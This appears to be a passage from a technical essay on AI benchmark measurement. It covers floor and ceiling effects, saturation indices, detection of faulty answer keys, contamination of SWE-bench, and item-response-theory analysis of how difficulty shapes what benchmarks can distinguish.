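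Allowing several attempts per task raises scores that would otherwise be near zero. If a system succeeds 2% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, called pass@12, is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. This takes twelve times the computation, and it is useless on multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options reaches 97% in 12 attempts. Scores based on different numbers of attempts also aren't comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer as reporting pass@12 for hacking challenges, often pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement, and "consensus@32" for multiple-choice questions on biological risk.

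Probability-based scores avoid the floor most directly, as bits-per-byte did for small models on mathematics problems. But a model can give the right answer more probability without choosing it more often. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the share of questions with such a correlation fell to 40%, because the wrong options' probabilities also shift as models grow. Using the Brier score didn't restore the relationship.

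### When a floor score reassures

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a floor score is usually good news for the developer. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), developers typically set a capability threshold and add safeguards when a model crosses it. If a model's score of zero is misleading, the developer therefore adds no safeguards even though the model may need them.

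Refusals can produce such a score. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested four models on chemistry questions related to weapons. In an open-ended version, o1 complied with 10–15% of dangerous requests and GPT-4o with 50%. Both had similar knowledge, with 70–75% accuracy, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A test that counted only dangerous answers would make o1 look far less capable than GPT-4o. To avoid this, OpenAI included versions of its models without refusals in the retailer test.

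OpenAI concluded from the absence of unaided solutions that it did "not consider them as posing a high autonomous operations risk". It ran 30 trials of the retailer scenario in each configuration. Thirty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt, and an attacker with that rate would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 70% of the time. For the easier scenario, with 16 trials, the same calculation gives 89%. The lack of successes alone therefore did not rule out that a model could complete the attack within a dozen tries.

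For the retailer scenario, the milestones support OpenAI's conclusion better than the zeros do, because the models didn't get very far without help. For the easier scenario, the milestones weaken it, because o4-mini was one step short. The result justified saying that these models, with that scaffold, could not reliably carry out either attack alone. It didn't show that they would be harmless in the hands of someone who could supply the missing code, and OpenAI described its hacking results as likely lower bounds on the models' abilities.

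Irregular, an outside company that evaluated the same models, concluded more broadly that they posed no significant risk as a tool for cyberattacks, citing their inability to solve hard challenges among other limitations. In its later report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard challenges in one of Irregular's test suites at least once. That doesn't make the earlier judgement wrong for the earlier models, but it could quickly become outdated as newer models are released.

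More trials help only up to a point. By the formula above, showing that a harmful behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts with no occurrences. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if the true rate is low enough for a given testing budget, a clean result within that budget cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. It recommends that evaluators in such cases look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

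In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before them. If the model had ten attempts, as it did on AISI's other simulation, ten failures would also be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

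## Ceiling effects and saturation

A perfect score is the mirror image of a zero, because it puts a lower limit on a system's ability but no upper one.

Usually the best systems' scores fall within a few points of each other, somewhere below 100%, and the right response depends on the cause.

### Mastery, faulty items and stagnation

Scores may bunch near the ceiling because the systems have mastered the skill. If the items are sound and cover the skill the benchmark is named for, this is good news, and developers can move on to harder tasks.

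Faulty items can also stop scores from rising, either because the answer key is wrong or because automatic tests reject correct solutions. If 8% of a benchmark's items are faulty in these ways, a perfect system scores about 92%, and strong systems will bunch just below that. The only remedy is to repair or delete the faulty items.

In other cases, the top systems bunch at a low score, such as 30%, because the remaining items are too hard for all of them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this *stagnation*. They reserve *saturation* for benchmarks whose top models are statistically alike and also near the maximum score. Stagnation can end without any change to the benchmark. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, whose scores began to separate systems again after a breakthrough in how models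 work.

Scores alone don't show whether models have reached a benchmark's ceiling. Five models that score about 80% could have mastered everything except the faulty items, or they could all lack a skill that the remaining fifth of the items requires. Comparing their scores with human scores doesn't resolve this either, because models can score higher than humans and still differ clearly from each other.

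### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured how closely scores bunch at the top of 60 text-only benchmarks. They started from 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others that researchers often cite. They kept benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. Then 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each one, such as its age, size and answer format.

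Their *saturation index* takes four steps:

1. Take the score of the best model, s₁, and of the fifth-best, s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between them as √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/m), where m is the square root of the number of items.
3. Divide the gap by this standard error to get the normalised range, R.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. If a benchmark has 500 items, the best model scores 82% and the fifth-best scores 76%, then m is 22.4, the standard error is 12.1 points, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" at 0.7 or above, when the gap is less than 0.6 standard errors, and "very high" at 0.9 or above, when it is less than a third of a standard error.

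By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Larger test sets had lower saturation. The index was also slightly higher for older benchmarks. Several popular ideas about what protects a benchmark found little support:

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference | Only four private benchmarks |
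| Answer format | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No meaningful difference | None from age, which was similar |
| Language | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | English-only more saturated | English-only ones were 16 months older on average |
| Items made from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference | Few templated benchmarks |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Those with problems more saturated | They were about 21 months older on average |

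Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, for example, still separated the top models after years of use. Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert writing may help, because the two groups also differed in age. They also recommend broad collections such as BIG-Bench, but that advice isn't based on their data, which excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked an up-to-date leaderboard.

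### Weak points of the saturation index

The index treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it doesn't show whether scores are near the benchmark's actual ceiling. Five models bunched at 30% can get as high an index as five bunched at 95%, and the count of 29 therefore mixes saturation with stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores and that saturation and stagnation are hard to distinguish in practice.

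The choice of m matters even more. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the real sizes would have given the largest ones tiny standard errors. The formula therefore treats 500 items as 22, which raises the standard error for a model scoring 80% from 1.8 points to 8.5. An increase this large is hard to justify for every benchmark, even though prompts and scaffolds add noise that the ordinary formula leaves out.

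Here is the example benchmark again, with the same two scores and three values of m:

| Effective number of items, m | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.10 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 22.4 (square root) | 0.49 | 0.78 | High |
| 500 (real size) | 2.34 | 0.004 | Very low |

The real benchmarks also changed category when the settings changed. Only 11 of 60 (18%) stayed in the same category when the researchers switched from the square root to the real size, and 23% did when they ignored size. With the top three models instead of the top five, 48% stayed. The benchmarks' ranking was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between settings. The study is therefore a fair guide to which benchmarks are more saturated, but its claim that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on one setting.

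Using the real size wouldn't fix the index, though. If five equally able models each took a separate sample of items, the gap between the best and worst scores would typically be about 1.6 standard errors by chance. The index would then be about 0.07, which counts as "low" saturation, even though the benchmark couldn't distinguish the models. With the square root and 500 items, the same five models get about 0.89. The categories would mean more if the researchers had set them by simulating models of known ability. Comparing the models item by item would be even better, but that requires response matrices, and the study had only leaderboard scores.

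The finding about test size also follows partly from the formula. With scores of 82% and 76%, the index is 0.93 for a benchmark of 50 items and 0.34 for one of 10,000, because m grows with the number of items. In a statistical model that predicts the index from test size and other properties, test size will therefore have a strong link to the index whether or not large benchmarks last longer. The advice to build larger benchmarks is still sound, because they measure more precisely.

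The evidence on age is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and size had the most consistent effects. They suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target, but their data can't show the cause. The sample also leaves out old benchmarks whose leaderboards nobody updates, and many of those probably fell out of use because they were saturated. Including them might strengthen the trend.

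The study includes only four benchmarks with private test sets, too few for a firm conclusion about whether hiding the items protects against saturation. If it halved the risk, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and a difference of one could easily be due to chance. The slides nevertheless list private test sets among things with "no protective effect". The result for open-ended formats is more convincing because the two groups were about equal in size and age.

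### Finding wrong answer keys

If stronger models do worse on an item, its answer key may be wrong, as with the SQuAD items that have negative discrimination. Land and Bikel based a test on this pattern, using the four-parameter model and its upper limit, d.

They collected answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is better, and developers use them to test AI judges and *reward models*, which score other models' answers during training. The other three are multiple-choice versions of science and mathematics questions. The test takes three steps:

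1. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which models with higher overall accuracy tended to do better.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0.
3. Subtract the average log-likelihood of the first fit from that of the second.

With d = 1, the curve rises from the guessing floor to 100%. With d = 0, the formula becomes P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which falls from c to zero as ability grows. A positive result in step 3 therefore means the answers look more like those of an item that stronger models increasingly get "wrong".

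Suppose the weaker half of the models match the answer key and the stronger half don't. The best rising curve is nearly flat at 50%, with an average log-likelihood of about −0.69, while a steep falling curve fits almost perfectly, so the item's score is close to 0.69. Real items score lower because the pattern is less clean. For example, an item on business etiquette in Japan, whose reference answer states that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, scored 0.158.

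Fitting d freely works less well because the estimates pile up at the extremes. Of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted, 12,357 had a d above 0.999, so d was little use for ranking them. Forcing the two values gives every item a score, so researchers can review the most suspicious ones first.

To check the ranking, Land and Bikel had several strong models judge the reference answers, and GPT-5.4 combined their judgements to label each item correct, mislabelled or subjective. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled according to these labels. Of all 874 items with a positive score, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

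Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key came close, giving 91.5% in the top 200, so strong models' disagreement with the key is most of the signal. The fitted curves made more difference further down the list.

The 95% also measures agreement between one AI system and a group of others. GPT-5.4 is a strong model, so it may share mistakes with the strong models whose disagreement put an item on the list. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that all the strong models share. When Land and Bikel read the top items, they found the aggregator caught many real errors but sometimes accepted a key where "subjective" would have been fairer.

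A hard item with a tempting wrong option can produce the same falling curve as an item with a wrong answer key. The weakest models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger ones tend to choose the tempting option. The two cases can't be distinguished from the answers alone, so Land and Bikel treat a high score as a reason to review an item, not to change its key.

The suspicious items made up less than 1% of the items in the mathematics benchmarks, but 112 of 349 (32%) in the "hard" chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. In RM-Bench, the worse answer in each pair is a good answer with factual errors inserted. The hard version pairs a short correct answer with a long flawed one, and the short answer can contain so little that the long one is arguably better. Other errors came from older datasets whose answer keys later designers copied without checking.

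### Scores above the honest ceiling

The *honest ceiling* is the highest score a system can reach by answering correctly. If 10 of 100 multiple-choice items have wrong keys, the honest ceiling is 90%, and a system that scores 94% must have matched at least four wrong keys. It may have been lucky, or the reviewers may have overestimated the number of faulty items. More worryingly, the system may have seen the keys in training, or its developers may have optimised it for the benchmark's quirks. Either would probably have raised its score on the sound items too, by an unknown amount.

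Agreement with wrong keys can therefore be a warning sign even when the total score looks normal. Land and Bikel found that most reward models agreed with suspicious keys about as often as other models did. The exception was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on one of the seven benchmarks and agreed with 78% of the suspicious keys on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Skywork trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may overlap with the benchmarks. The model may also have learned the same labelling habits from similar data. Skywork hasn't released the training data, so Land and Bikel couldn't check.

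OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark with both faulty tests and tasks exposed in training. In the six months before the February audit, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the small gain. It examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

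They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

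If none of the 82 tasks could be solved honestly, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The real ceiling could be higher, because a model can sometimes guess the name that a test expects, or lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed.

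OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, these are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. One of them required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced the parameter, a detail the model could only have learned in training.

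To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so given only a task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

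OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, then found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

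Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests miss incomplete solutions, but these don't lower the ceiling for correct solutions. They made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers'. Subtracting them from the broken tasks leaves 23.3% or 24.7% of the benchmark unfair to correct solutions, for a ceiling of about 75–77%. The best score was above that by either count. OpenAI found much less evidence of exposure in training than for SWE-bench Verified, so models may have passed some unfair tests by guessing what the original programmers did. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few points at the top of this benchmark is weak evidence of which model writes better software.

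### Saturated tests in safety decisions

OpenAI uses coding scores like these to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and a ceiling is a bigger problem for those decisions than for a leaderboard. When a model scores near the maximum, the items are too easy to show whether it is below a risk threshold.

A saturated test can still be a reason for caution. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports two tests of designing ways to obtain a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a notable result. Anthropic can't prove that the model could help someone build a known weapon, but it treats the model as if it could and applies the matching safeguards, which may make the model somewhat less convenient for users than necessary if the risk is overestimated.

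A saturated test does not support a claim of low risk. For example, Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate people. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people.

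The largest effect was on assessing whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of the automated tests for this, and Anthropic didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. The card still rates the risk as low, but cites an August report in which Anthropic said it had become less confident, partly because its "most concrete task-based evaluations have saturated".

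Three other kinds of evidence now support the judgement. Anthropic's staff used the model in their daily work and didn't find it close to replacing them. The model's score on an index of general capability roughly followed the trend of its recent predecessors. Internal measurements, many of which Anthropic keeps secret, didn't show that AI had doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period. Daily use may be more realistic than a test, but none of this evidence has a known margin of error, and outsiders can check little of it.

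METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and noted that most of the autonomy tests were saturated. Anthropic's judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees.

Outside evaluators have run into the same problem. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't set the limit and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend of earlier models, mistakes in the model's work and information from Anthropic.

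Extrapolating from a trend works only if the new model follows it, and a saturated test can't show whether it does. In November, METR (2026) made a similar judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but was uncertain.

Without a test score to settle the question, people can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the decision that the AI research threshold still doesn't apply. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic's criterion is a sustained doubling. On biological weapons, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher result would have changed it.

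A ceiling can also hide a difference between two models. According to the research group Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were nearly saturated. The April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Some people also underestimated Mythos Preview because their results came from an earlier, weaker version.

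Anthropic found that two additional scores separated recent models better than the original ones on one biology test. The test asks a model to predict how well RNA sequences work and to design better ones. Anthropic originally reported how well the predictions matched reality across all sequences and how well the best design worked. It now also reports the match on the top 5% of sequences and how well the median design worked. It kept the original scores for comparison with people, because the 57 human participants had worked towards them.

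For GPT-5.2, OpenAI described its full test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) as "highly saturated" and removed the items that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had always handled safely. Deleting such items spreads out the percentages but, as with items 1 and 2 of the invented matrix, adds no evidence about which model is safer. When its test of whether models produce forbidden content became "relatively saturated", OpenAI instead wrote a new set of items based on difficult conversations from real use.

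## How the distribution of difficulty shapes what a benchmark distinguishes

A designer who knows how many items a benchmark will have still has to decide how hard to make them. For example, two benchmarks might each have 40 Rasch items. In the *peaked* one, every item has difficulty 0. The *spread* one has difficulties from −3.9 to 3.9 logits in steps of 0.2.

| Ability θ | Peaked: expected score | Peaked: standard error | Spread: expected score | Spread: standard error |
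|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.32 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.36 | 62% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.49 | 73% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.74 | 84% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.94 | 96% | 0.86 |

The values for negative abilities mirror these. The peaked benchmark measures ability more precisely within about 1.9 logits of zero, and the spread benchmark is more precise everywhere else. Score gains follow the same pattern. Moving from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises the score by 23 points on the peaked benchmark and 12 on the spread one, while moving from θ = 4 to θ = 5 raises it by 1.1 points on the peaked benchmark and 4.7 on the spread one.

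### Why rearranging items adds no information

The spread benchmark's gains at the ends come out of its precision in the middle. This follows because an item's information over the whole ability scale always adds up to its discrimination, a. In the two-parameter model, the proof is short:

1. The slope of the item's curve is P′ = aP(1 − P), and its information is a²P(1 − P), so the information is a times the slope.
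2. The area under the information curve is therefore a times the total rise of P from the lowest ability to the highest.
3. P rises from 0 to 1, so the area is a.
4. Test information is the sum of the items' information, so the area under the test information curve is the sum of the discriminations.

Changing an item's difficulty, b, shifts its curve along the ability scale without changing how far the curve rises, so the total information doesn't depend on b. Both 40-item benchmarks have a total of 40, but the peaked one has 10 units of information at θ = 0 and 0.27 at θ = 5, while the spread one has 4.8 at θ = 0 and 1.3 at θ = 5.

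For Rasch items, the slope of the expected score is the test information divided by the number of items, so a benchmark is most informative at the abilities where its score rises fastest. The score can rise by only 100 points between the weakest possible system and the strongest, and the item difficulties determine where on the ability scale that rise happens.

A designer can increase the total information by adding items, writing items that discriminate better, or making the answers harder to guess. With a guessing floor c, the same integral is a(1 + c ln c/(1 − c)), which comes to 0.31a for a true-or-false question, 0.54a for a four-option one and 0.74a for a ten-option one. A four-option item therefore provides a little over half the information of an open-ended item with the same discrimination, whatever its difficulty.

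### Signal bandwidth as a set of abilities

Since the standard error is 1/√I(θ), the signal bandwidth for a required standard error s is the set of all θ where the test information is at least 1/s².

| Required standard error | Gap between two systems it can detect | Peaked benchmark | Spread benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 logits | −1.4 to 1.4 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.4 logits | −2.1 to 2.1 | −2.6 to 2.6 |
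| 1.0 | 2.8 logits | −3.6 to 3.6 | −5.4 to 5.4 |

The second column is 1.96 × √2 × s, the smallest gap at which two equally noisy ability estimates differ at 95% confidence. Which benchmark has more bandwidth depends on the precision required. With a limit of 1.0, the spread benchmark has 50% more bandwidth than the peaked one, but with a limit of 0.4 it has none, because its information never reaches the necessary 6.25 units.

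The fixed area also limits the bandwidth. If the information is at least 1/s² over a total width W, the area is at least W/s², so W can't exceed s² times the sum of the discriminations. For 40 Rasch items and a standard error limit of s = 0.4, that maximum is 6.4 logits. The peaked benchmark reaches only 2.9 logits, because some of its information falls outside the band and the middle of the band has more than the minimum.

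The better shape also depends on the number of items. With 80 items and the same standard error limit of 0.4, the peaked benchmark's range is −2.4 to 2.4 and the spread one's is −3.5 to 3.5. With 40 items, the spread design has the wider range only if the limit is above about 0.48, and with 500 items that threshold falls to about 0.13. A benchmark with several hundred good items can therefore cover a wide range of difficulty precisely, but one with 30 has to give up some range or some precision.

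The bandwidth can have gaps. *Test information by ability*, part of an online text on the D-score, a scale of child development, gives an example of badly placed items. The test has a high peak of information at 33 on the scale and another at 65, but none between 40 and 50. Such a test could separate children near either peak but could hardly separate those in between.

Bandwidth describes how precisely a benchmark measures one system's ability, but ranking systems correctly also depends on how far apart their abilities are. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, distinguished a test's discriminating power at an ability level from its "effective discrimination" for a particular group. A few people with widely spaced abilities in a range the test measures poorly may be easier to rank than many people with nearly equal abilities at the test's most precise point.

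### Which shape suits which purpose

Lord proved that if all items are equally related to the ability, a test discriminates best at a chosen level when every item has the same difficulty and a person at that level has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. Lord (1951), in *Considerations Regarding an Experimental Study of Peaked and Unpeaked Tests*, already treated the advantage of this peaked design as a recognised fact for pass/fail tests.

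When a test is used to select people above a cutoff, the difficulty of its items should match the ability of the people near that cutoff. Lord's example is a single scholarship for the best of 100 candidates. He recommended items that the two ablest candidates would each answer correctly about half the time, whereas a common rule of the time would have called for items that only one or two of the hundred could answer. For a danger threshold, the same approach means using items that a model exactly at the threshold would solve half the time, even if nearly all existing models fail them or nearly all solve them.

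Multiple-choice items distinguish test takers best at a success rate above 50%. Lord (1952), in *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests to the Distribution*, calculated that items should be somewhat easier than the midpoint between chance and a perfect score. With four options the midpoint is 62.5%, and under the three-parameter formula information peaks at a success rate of about 68%.

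*A Theory of Test Scores* argues that a peaked test usually beats a spread one for nearly everyone in the group, not only for those near a cutoff. In Lord's main comparison, the spread test was better only for people more than about two and a half standard deviations from the average. Lord's items correlated 0.447 with ability, which makes one standard deviation of that group about 0.85 logits. The peaked test was therefore better out to about 2.1 logits from the average, which fits the 40-item example.

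AI systems can differ by far more than that. If the weakest model on a leaderboard solves 5% of a peaked benchmark and the strongest solves 95%, their abilities are 5.9 logits apart, and Lord's advice no longer holds for the models at either end. Lord attached a similar condition, that the correlations between items should not be extraordinarily high. When items are highly correlated, a group's differences in ability are large compared with the range of ability over which each item can distinguish its members.

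A peaked test can also exaggerate the differences among people whose ability is far from the test's centre. Weiss simulated a 50-item peaked test on groups with little variation in true ability (a standard deviation of about 0.13). For a group at the test's centre, the scores converted to the ability scale had about the right spread. For a group 1.8 units above the centre, their standard deviation was 0.76, almost six times the true value, and their average was 0.50 too high. Someone comparing strong models on an easy benchmark could mistake such noise for real differences in ability.

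A benchmark for tracking progress over years needs a spread of difficulty, but the spread needn't be centred on today's systems. If the spread benchmark's items ran from −2 to 6 instead of −4 to 4, the standard error at θ = 5 would fall from 0.86 to 0.52, while at θ = 0 it would rise only from 0.46 to 0.48. Weak systems would be measured less precisely, with the standard error at θ = −3 rising to 0.86, but that is a good trade-off if abilities are mostly going up.

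### Discrimination without the right difficulty

Steeper items provide more total information but concentrate it over a narrower range of ability, so their position on the difficulty scale matters more. Zhou and colleagues fitted the four-parameter model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, in a paper published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. The fit used responses from eight strong models and four much weaker ones, chosen so that some items would separate the two groups.

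The benchmarks with the hardest items on average were TheoremQA (university-level science questions), Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Even in the harder benchmarks, many items had a difficulty of about 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities above 3.0. Under the Rasch formula, a model with an ability of 3.0 solves an item of difficulty 1.0 about 88% of the time. These benchmarks therefore measured average models well but did little to distinguish the strongest models from each other.

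Their rankings of the benchmarks show what discrimination is worth at the wrong level:

| Benchmark | Rank for average difficulty | Rank for average discrimination | Rank for average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| TheoremQA | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| MATH | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 8 | 2 | 11 |

The two benchmarks with the steepest items gave the least information, and the two with the flattest items gave the most. This can happen because a steep item gives less information than a flatter one about systems whose ability is far from the item's difficulty.

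Zhou and colleagues then picked small sets of items in different ways and compared each set's ranking of the models with a reference ranking from two public arenas, where people vote for the better of two answers. For the strong models alone, the full set of items had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.24 with the arenas. The 1,000 most discriminating items reached 0.38, and scores on them had a variance of zero to four decimal places. The 1,000 items with the most information reached 0.90. These correlations fit a group of seven models, or 21 pairs, with the full set ordering 13 pairs the same way as the arenas and the most informative 1,000 items ordering 20.

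Choosing the item set with the larger score spread would have been a mistake. With the weak models included, scores on the 1,000 most discriminating items had a variance of 0.181, compared with 0.004 on the 1,000 most informative items. But the most discriminating items only separated strong models from weak ones.

Seven models is a small sample, and the arenas measure people's preferences, which depend only partly on ability. Twelve systems are also far too few to estimate four parameters per item with any confidence. The order of the benchmarks is probably more trustworthy than any single item's value, and the main contrast matches the theory's prediction.

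### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* describes the shape of a benchmark's difficulty distribution with two numbers. The researchers fitted Rasch's model to each of 25 benchmarks, with a guessing floor for multiple-choice items, and rescaled the difficulties so that the easiest item was at 0 and the hardest at 1. A system's average score equals the average of its success curve over this scale, weighted by the share of items at each difficulty.

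The first number measures *mismatch* with a target distribution, which sets how much each level of difficulty should count. It is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the items would have to move to match the target. When the items and target positions are each sorted by difficulty and paired in order, the mismatch is the average distance between pairs. For example, four items at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, with evenly spaced targets at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, have distances of 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125, so the mismatch is about 0.24.

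Mismatch limits how far a benchmark can distort a comparison. If the gap between two systems' success rates never changes faster than a steady rate of L over the full difficulty scale, the benchmark's gap and the target's gap differ by at most L times the mismatch. For example, if system A's lead over B grows steadily from zero on the easiest items to 40 points on the hardest, an even spread of difficulty would show A ahead by 20 points. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, has a mismatch of 0.164 with an even spread, so its gap would differ from 20 points by at most 6.6, and A would still lead. The same limit would not guarantee the order of two systems separated by only one or two points, which is the size of lead people usually argue about.

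Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 with an even spread. The largest mismatches were in ScienceQA (0.178), MATH-500 and the programming set MBPP+ (0.163). The researchers chose the 0.10 threshold themselves.

### Whether an even spread is the right target

All of this depends on the target distribution of difficulty. The researchers offer an even spread only as a default for someone who doesn't know which difficulties matter, and they prove that it is the best choice in one sense. If we know the average gap between two systems over the difficulty scale but not where the gap lies, any uneven target could miss part of it by giving little weight to the difficulties where the systems differ. Only the even target always shows the full average gap.

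The proof is correct, but most of its conclusion is built into its assumptions. The "average gap" it preserves gives equal weight to equal stretches of the 0-to-1 scale. A different scale, such as one based on odds instead of log-odds, would make a different set of items "even". It is also rare to know nothing about which difficulties matter. Someone testing for a danger threshold does know, and a benchmark peaked at those difficulties would suit that person even though it would count as badly mismatched.

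Rescaling every benchmark to run from 0 to 1 also removes its width, which bandwidth depends on. Forty items spaced evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 then get the same mismatch as forty spaced evenly between −4 and 4, although the first set is nearly the peaked benchmark and the second is the spread one.

The stretching also depends on the two most extreme items. The 40-item spread benchmark has a mismatch of about 0.006 and a largest gap of 0.03. Adding one item with a difficulty of 7.8 squeezes the other forty into the lowest two-thirds of the scale. This raises the mismatch to 0.15 and the largest gap to 0.33, which puts the benchmark over both of the study's thresholds. Extreme items also have the least certain difficulty estimates. The researchers' prior, a bell curve centred on 0, limits how extreme these estimates can be, but it therefore also affects where the ends of the scale are.

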